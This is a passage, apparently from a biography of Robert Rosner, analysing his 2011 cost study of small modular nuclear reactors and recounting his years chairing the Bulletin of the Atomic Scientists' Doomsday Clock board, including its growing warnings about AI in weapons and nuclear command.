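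The first argument for small reactors was safety. A small reactor gives off less heat after shutdown. The designs put the main components inside a single vessel, so no large outside pipe can break and drain the cooling water. They also place the reactor in an underground pool, which dampens shaking from earthquakes, and need only batteries for emergency power. In 2011 the designs were still on paper, with detailed engineering 10–20% complete.

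To avoid favouring any manufacturer, Rosner and Goldberg used a hypothetical plant of six 100-megawatt reactors, or modules. They estimated its levelised cost, the average price per megawatt-hour that would pay for building, financing and running it over its lifetime. The first plant would be largely custom-made. A factory would then produce 12 modules a year, enough for eight more plants in four years, and later plants would benefit from the experience gained by then.

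| | First plant | Fifth plant | Mature plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment, buildings and site work | $2.84 billion | $2.23 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Allowance for the unexpected | 35% | 26% | 15% |
| Construction cost per kilowatt, before interest | $7,908 | $5,882 | $4,778 |
| Levelised cost per megawatt-hour | $91 | $71 | $61 |

A smaller allowance for unexpected costs accounts for more than a quarter of the fall in construction cost between the first plant and the mature one. If that allowance stayed at 35%, the mature plant would cost about $5,600 per kilowatt.

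Interest rates matter as much. About $40 of the mature plant's $61 repays the cost of building it and covers dismantling. Rosner and Goldberg assumed that investors would accept an average return of 5.2% a year above inflation, the low end of their range. At 8%, with repayment over 40 years, the same plant's electricity would cost at least $77.

Even the mature plant would cost more per kilowatt than the $4,220 they estimated for a large reactor. Their case for small reactors therefore depended on the lower total cost of a plant. Two large reactors would cost $11 billion, while the average American utility that owned nuclear plants had revenues of about $13 billion a year. Moody's, the credit rating agency, called such projects a "bet the farm" undertaking. A plant of six small reactors would cost about $3 billion and take two to three years to build rather than four. The owner could also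 add reactors as demand grew. With less money at risk, lenders might charge less interest.

### How the learning curve works

Rosner and Goldberg assumed that costs fall by 10% every time the total number of modules doubles. If a plant's equipment costs C₀ when the total reaches N₀ modules, then at N modules it costs

C = C₀ × 0.9^(log₂(N/N₀))

The reactors and steam generators for the first plant, modules 1 to 6, cost $1,430 million. The fifth plant brings the total to 30 modules, five times as many, or 2.32 doublings. Multiplying $1,430 million by 0.9 to the power 2.32 gives about $1,120 million, close to the $1,118 million in the study. Savings come more slowly as the total grows, because each doubling takes as many new modules as all the previous ones together. The factory needs half a year to go from 6 to 12 modules and two years to go from 24 to 48.

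The result depends heavily on the 10% rate. Rosner and Goldberg called this rate conservative and pointed to savings in naval shipbuilding. But they took it from a 2004 University of Chicago study, which had called 10% "aggressive" for nuclear construction and 5% a medium rate. At 5%, reaching $1,118 million would take about 167 modules instead of 30, and the factory would need more than 13 years to make them instead of two. At 3%, the lowest plausible rate in the 2004 study, it would take more than 1,600 modules, far more than the 240 that Rosner and Goldberg expected one factory to make in its lifetime.

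Rosner and Goldberg also probably worked backwards, from what they called the "best achievable" cost of a mature plant to the cost of the first. The mature plant's equipment costs are round numbers, such as $1,000 million and $300 million, and each equipment cost for the first plant is 1.43 times as high. If they did work backwards, the curve shows how costs might fall to the mature plant's level but gives no independent reason to expect that they will. Their sensitivity test paired an expensive first plant with fast learning and a cheap one with slow learning. They did not test the worst case for an investor, an expensive first plant followed by slow learning.

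### Breaking even with gas

Rosner and Goldberg estimated that electricity from natural gas, the main competitor, would cost $60 to $80 per megawatt-hour. The lower figure assumed that gas would stay at its historical average of $5.45 per million British thermal units, and the higher one assumed a price one standard deviation, or $2.53, above that. At a 10% learning rate, small reactors would match the higher figure after 18 modules, or three plants, and come close to the lower one after 54 modules, or nine plants.

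Someone would have to pay the difference until then. A 600-megawatt plant running 90% of the time produces about 4.7 million megawatt-hours a year. At $91 per megawatt-hour, the first plant's electricity would cost roughly $50 million to $150 million a year more than electricity from gas. Rosner and Goldberg proposed that the government start by paying half the cost of detailed design, which they put at about $1 billion for each type of reactor, and that it support several types to encourage competition. Manufacturers would recover their half, and the $300 million cost of equipping a factory, from the first nine plants. To help the first buyers, Rosner and Goldberg suggested shared ownership, state and local incentives, and long-term contracts to sell the power, including to federal agencies.

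The Heritage Foundation's *A Big Future for Small Nuclear Reactors?* (2011) had argued against such help a few months earlier, on the grounds that subsidies had already made the large-reactor industry inefficient and would do the same to small reactors. The Department of Energy nevertheless began a programme in 2012 to share design and licensing costs equally with manufacturers. It chose two designs, mPower and NuScale, but the companies behind mPower abandoned that design in 2017.

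Natural gas stayed cheaper than Rosner and Goldberg had assumed. From 2012 to 2024, the annual average of the benchmark US price exceeded $5.45 only in 2022. They had warned that the 2011 market price was already below their low case, but they expected it to rise by the 2020s.

### Lost economies of scale

Critics such as the physicist M. V. Ramana argue that reactors became large because one with ten times the output does not need ten times as much steel and concrete or ten times as many operators. By a common engineering rule, the cost of a plant rises as its capacity to the power 0.6. A 100-megawatt reactor would then cost about a quarter as much as a 1,000-megawatt one, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. If the cost of small reactors fell 10% each time the total number built doubled, the manufacturer would have to build more than 400 of them to make up that difference, even if large reactors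 never became cheaper.

That calculation overstates the cost of a small reactor if its design is simpler than a scaled-down large one. The designs that Rosner and Goldberg described omit the main cooling pumps and large pipes, and several reactors on one site can share staff and buildings. On their figures, a mature small plant would cost only about 13% more per kilowatt than a large one. The dispute is over how much of the extra cost of small size a simpler design can avoid, and no one can settle it without building several such reactors.

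Large reactors turned out to be a poor basis for comparison. Two at Vogtle in Georgia, which Rosner and Goldberg's $11 billion figure would have covered, entered service in 2023 and 2024 at a cost of more than $30 billion, including interest. That cost supports Rosner and Goldberg's warning about the financial danger of large projects, but also shows how unreliable estimates can be for reactors that nobody has yet built.

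### The Utah project and reactors in 2026

The first real test of the American market was a plant that NuScale planned with the Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, a group of local electricity suppliers. The plant would have had six 77-megawatt reactors at the Idaho National Laboratory. In January 2023 its expected cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, and the target price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Too few suppliers signed up to buy the power, and the partners cancelled the project that November.

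The $89 price was after a federal subsidy of about $30. Without it, the price would have been about $119, or roughly $91 in 2011 dollars, the same as Rosner and Goldberg's estimate for a first plant. The match is partly luck, because the plant would have cost about $20,000 per kilowatt to build, including interest and inflation, while their comparable figure was about $8,400, or around $11,000 in 2022 dollars. The price of the power rose much less than the cost of the plant because public utilities can borrow cheaply and the government had promised to pay part of the construction cost.

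Rosner and Goldberg had warned that a first plant would struggle to compete. The cancellation therefore counts against their construction estimate and their hope that incentives would attract a first buyer. It provides little evidence about the learning curve, because there was no second plant to compare with the first.

They planned to deploy small reactors by 2020, but no American utility yet operates a plant of the kind they described. Political support is strong. In *Summary of Testimony*, Korsnick (2026) told Congress in June, on behalf of the nuclear industry, that tax incentives, demonstration programmes and executive orders had greatly increased the industry's momentum.

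The first Western test of the learning curve may come in Canada, where Ontario's publicly owned power company is building the first of four 300-megawatt reactors at Darlington. The budget, approved in 2025, is C$20.9 billion. Of that, C$6.1 billion is for the first reactor and C$1.6 billion is for systems that all four will share. That leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the other three, 28% less than for the first. Rosner and Goldberg's 10% rate would give an average saving of about 15%, so the budget depends on faster learning than they assumed.

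## Chairing the Doomsday Clock board as its AI warnings grew, 2015–2026

Rosner wrote about reactor safety for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* after the Fukushima accident, and by February 2015 he was co-chair of its Science and Security Board, which sets the Doomsday Clock each year. University of Chicago scientists who had helped develop the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin* in 1945. It is now a nonprofit organisation with a magazine and a free website. The Clock first appeared in 1947, with midnight representing the destruction of civilisation. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed it for the magazine's cover, chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked right.

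### How the board sets the time

The *Bulletin*'s editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, originally decided where to set the Clock. In 1953 he moved it to two minutes to midnight, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested thermonuclear weapons. The Science and Security Board now decides after consulting the Board of Sponsors, which had 15 Nobel laureates in 2019. Members of the Science and Security Board also advise the magazine's editors and follow trends in nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies, the *Bulletin*'s category for other dangers such as AI, cyberattack and engineered biology.

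The board's discussions begin in the autumn, and the announcement follows in January. While Rosner was chair, John Mecklin, the editor-in-chief, turned the members' contributions into a single text. Rachel Bronson, then the organisation's chief executive, thanked him in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new abnormal* (2019) for helping to "blend differences in viewpoints and multiple voices into a unified statement". Any particular sentence in these statements may therefore not be Rosner's own.

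In early 2020 the board had 18 members, including specialists in nuclear policy, climate, cybersecurity, biological threats and military technology, but no AI researcher. The Board of Sponsors, which could advise on the Clock's setting but did not decide it, did have an AI researcher, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. He joined in March 2017, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meet our new board members* (2017). Another sponsor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the risks of AI.

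### Rosner's terms and the settings

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) described Rosner as co-chair when it named Bronson its new director that February. In March 2017 he shared the post with Lynn Eden, a Stanford scholar who studies how military officers plan for nuclear war. He was sole chair by January 2018, and the Bulletin's annual report *75 years and counting* (2021) still lists him as chair. By the next Clock setting, in January 2022, the board had two new co-chairs. The University of Chicago named one as Sharon Squassoni, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, and The Weather Network (2022) named the other as Daniel Holz, an astrophysicist at the university. Rosner therefore gave up the chair sometime in 2021.

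He had left the board altogether by December 2022, when he was about to become the 2023 president of the American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States.

| January | Time to midnight | Rosner's post |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 | 3 minutes | Co-chair |
| 2017 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | Co-chair |
| 2018, 2019 | 2 minutes | Chair |
| 2020, 2021 | 100 seconds | Chair |
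| 2022 | 100 seconds | No longer chair |
| 2023, 2024 | 90 seconds | Off the board |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Off the board |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Off the board |

The board moved the Clock to two minutes to midnight mainly because of North Korea. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), it cited the country's test of an apparent thermonuclear device in September 2017 and, two months later, of a missile with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres. President Trump and Kim Jong-un, the North Korean leader, were trading threats. The United States and Russia had no arms control negotiations under way for the first time in many years. The board considered the nuclear, climate and disinformation dangers enough to justify moving the Clock, and added that American unpredictability had worsened a breakdown in diplomacy.

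A year later Trump and Kim had met and toned down their threats. But the United States had left the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and announced it would leave the INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles. Carbon dioxide emissions were rising again after several flat years. The board kept the Clock at two minutes and warned readers not to take this as a sign of stability.

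In January 2020 the board moved the Clock to 100 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. In its statement, which appears in full in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Annual Report 2019*, the board judged the dangers at least as great as in the previous two years. It moved the Clock mainly because political leaders were dismantling the treaties and institutions that had kept those dangers under control, with nothing to replace them. It also called online disinformation a "threat multiplier", because people who cannot agree on the facts will struggle to agree on a response. The Clock thus reflects judgements about at least two things, the size of the dangers and the ability of governments to manage them.

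The second judgement also explains the 2021 setting. The board took the poor response to COVID-19 as evidence that governments were unprepared for anything worse, though it did not regard the pandemic itself as a threat to civilisation. It wrote that the year's bad news might by itself have justified moving the Clock closer to midnight. But it weighed this against the election of an American president who accepted climate science and supported international cooperation, and left the Clock at 100 seconds.

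### What the board said about AI

In its 2018 statement, the board warned of autonomous weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision, though it did not use the term "artificial intelligence." It also warned of the hacking of power and financial systems and the misuse of gene editing. It urged countries to create institutions to deal with such technologies, especially autonomous weapons and synthetic biology.

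In 2019 the board said AI was advancing rapidly and with little management. It was still particularly worried about weapons that kill without supervision. It also expected AI to have growing military, economic and social effects, and called for international cooperation to encourage the benefits and limit the harm.

In 2020 the board went further, describing AI's progress as "frenzied" and reporting that armed forces were using AI in command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. Research and experience had shown that these systems were vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. The board concluded that, given AI's known shortcomings, nuclear command had to remain "firmly in the hands of human decision makers".

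In 2019 the *Bulletin*'s Matt Field had reported on two American experts who wanted to use AI in the country's nuclear command system. In the same 2020 statement the board warned that hypersonic missiles would leave a country under attack much less time to respond. A government with only minutes to judge whether an attack is real has a reason to let software help it decide. If someone deceives the software or it makes a mistake, people would have little time to catch the error, and the government could start a nuclear war over a false alarm.

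The 2021 statement does not discuss AI. Its section on disruptive technologies covers false information about COVID-19, preparation for future pandemics and the possible misuse of biology. But Jerry Brown, the former governor of California and the *Bulletin*'s executive chair, wrote in his own letter in the same annual report that AI made nuclear danger worse.

The warnings grew for three years under Rosner's chairmanship and then disappeared from the statement for a year. The board wrote mostly about AI as a component of weapons, which could make a war more likely or more deadly. In 2020 it mentioned "marginally controlled AI development" as a concern in its own right, but did not explain how that might lead to a catastrophe. The board ended each statement with a list of steps for governments, but after an item on autonomous weapons in 2018, it included no measure on AI in any list up to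 2021. In 2020, for example, it asked the United States and Russia to discuss cyberwarfare, missile defence, weapons in space and hypersonic missiles, but not AI.

### What Rosner said in his own name

Rosner's public statements as chair were more general than the board's. When Bronson became director in 2015, he praised her knowledge of energy issues close to his own interests, from Canada's tar sands to the prospects of American nuclear plants at a time of cheap gas. Two years later, welcoming three new board members, he said scientific knowledge was essential to any discussion of technological progress, but "the ability to analyze policy and cultural ramifications is also essential".

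In January 2018 he and the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Board of Sponsors, explained the move to two minutes in an opinion article for the *Washington Post*. They named cyberthreats among the dangers but not AI.

Rosner made his strongest statement on technology in *Welcoming new board members* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, October 2019). The article introduced Asha George, a specialist in biological defence, and Robert Latiff, a retired Air Force general who had written a book on how technology will change war. Rosner said that the "breakneck speed" of technological breakthroughs brought great benefits but also ethical and security concerns worthy of science fiction. He wanted the board to "separate fact from fiction" and confront these problems before it was too late to control them. He named no particular technology, but given Latiff's expertise, he may well have had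 military AI in mind. The board warned about AI in command systems three months later.

Rosner was more specific about nuclear weapons. With Eden, his former co-chair, he wrote a *Bulletin* article on what the United States should and should not rebuild in its ageing nuclear weapons complex. Eden had studied nuclear war planning, while Rosner had run a research centre funded by the weapons programme and a laboratory owned by the same government department.

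At the 2021 announcement, held online because of the pandemic, Rosner and fellow board member Suzet McKinney revealed the Clock. Three other members then spoke about biological threats, climate and nuclear weapons. The press release, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *This is your COVID-19 wake-up call* (2021), quotes seven people but not Rosner.

In CNN's *The most dangerous situation humanity has ever faced* (2021), published the same day, Brown and Rosner acknowledged some encouraging signs but argued that moving the Clock back "would provide false hope" when the world needed urgent action. They ended by asking whether people would recognise their shared vulnerability to climate change and nuclear weapons, as the pandemic had forced them to do with disease. They wanted countries to replace "narrow nationalism" with "planetary realism", which meant accepting that all nations have deep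 interests in common.

In this argument, Brown and Rosner treated the Clock as both a measurement of danger and a message to the public, and judged a possible setting partly by how people would react. These purposes are in tension, because the public's reaction should play no part in a measurement of danger.

### Criticism of the Clock

The psychologist Steven Pinker attacked the Clock on these grounds in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He called it a political stunt with no objective indicator behind it, and noted that it stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, but at five in the much calmer year of 2007. William Perry, a former US defence secretary who later chaired the Board of Sponsors, put the odds that the 1962 crisis would get out of control and destroy civilisation at about even, which makes the comparison more awkward. The *Bulletin* answers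 that the crisis was over within weeks, while the Clock is meant to follow longer trends. That fairly describes what the Clock can do, but it also means that the Clock may miss the moments of greatest danger.

Alex Barasch complained in *Slate* in 2018 that the *Bulletin* did not explain its method or try to quantify it. The board's statements give reasons at length but no rule for converting them into minutes or seconds, and the reasoning can change from year to year. In 2021 the board counted the new American administration's intentions in the world's favour, while acknowledging that they had not yet produced substantive progress. In the press release for the next year's setting, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) explained that the Clock is set on evidence of action or inaction, not on signs of good intentions. By that standard, the board might have moved the Clock closer to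 midnight in 2021.

Bronson and Holz have since described the Clock as a metaphor that conveys "a snapshot of the scientific opinion" on how much risk humanity faces. This is a better defence, because a panel can reach a sensible judgement without a formula. It also means that 100 seconds is not a probability, and a move from 120 seconds to 100 does not mean catastrophe has become a sixth more likely. A survey of expert opinion would normally show how far the experts disagreed, but the *Bulletin* publishes one time and one agreed text, so readers cannot tell whether the board was nearly unanimous or badly split.

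Another objection is that the Clock mixes different dangers. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on existential risk, has called the mixture a "grab bag" that may leave people feeling paralysed. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people in a day, while climate change does its damage over decades, and the two call for different policies. The Clock's time doesn't show which danger has grown. The board answers that the dangers interact, because disinformation obstructs action on all of them and the same weakened institutions have to deal with them. This is a good reason to discuss the dangers together, but a weaker reason to reduce them to a single number.

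The mixture also makes comparisons with the past difficult. The world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads in the 1980s and about 13,000 in 2021, yet the Clock was closer to midnight in 2021 than at any time in the Cold War. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why the world is closer than ever to doomsday* (2020), the organisation's leaders attributed the Clock's position to a new kind of nuclear peril, the addition of climate change and a corrupted information environment. How convincing this is depends on the relative weight one gives to the number of weapons and to the agreements and habits that prevent their use. Thirteen thousand warheads are still enough for a catastrophe, so the board had reason to look beyond the count. But it did not show that the controls of 2020 were weaker than those of the 1950s, when hardly any arms control treaties existed.

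Critics also worry that people stop paying attention to constant warnings. The *Bulletin*'s count of news stories offers some support for this. It fell by about two thirds, from 7,580 in the two weeks after the 2020 announcement to 2,465 after the one in 2021. But the 2021 announcement was less newsworthy because it left the clock at the record set in 2020, and it competed for coverage with the pandemic and a new president's first full week in office. The two counts may also cover different periods.

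Brown answered those who call the Clock a gimmick by asking how else anyone could convey the seriousness of the situation. He added that even a one in a hundred chance that the warnings were right would make this a truly dangerous moment. That is a sound argument for taking the risks seriously, but it would justify almost any setting close to midnight.

Bronson argued in 2021 that the events of 2020 had made the sceptics' criticisms look "seriously misplaced". The pandemic supported the board's complaint that politicians were undermining science and international cooperation. It is weaker evidence for the clock's setting, since the board did not consider COVID-19 the kind of catastrophe that midnight represents.

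### AI and the Clock after Rosner

The Clock next moved in January 2023, to 90 seconds. Brown and Holz (2023) attributed the change largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. ChatGPT had appeared two months earlier, and by January 2024 the board was giving AI much more attention. In its 2024 statement, the board called the rapid advance of generative AI one of the most significant technological developments of the year. It reported that some respected experts feared for humanity's survival, while others thought such talk distracted from harms AI was already causing. The board did not take sides, but it warned that putting AI in control of nuclear weapons could threaten humanity directly.

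In January 2025 the board moved the Clock forward one second, to 89 seconds to midnight. By then armies were using AI to help select targets in wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and the board asked how far governments would let machines make military decisions, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

Holz was chair when the board set the Clock at 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. The board's main reason was increasingly aggressive and nationalistic behaviour by Russia, China, the United States and other major countries. It also criticised the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety, and warned that AI could spread disinformation and help people design new pathogens. This time its list of steps for governments included AI, with a call for the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for its military use, above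 all in nuclear command. In 2020, the board under Rosner had asked for humans to stay in charge of nuclear command.
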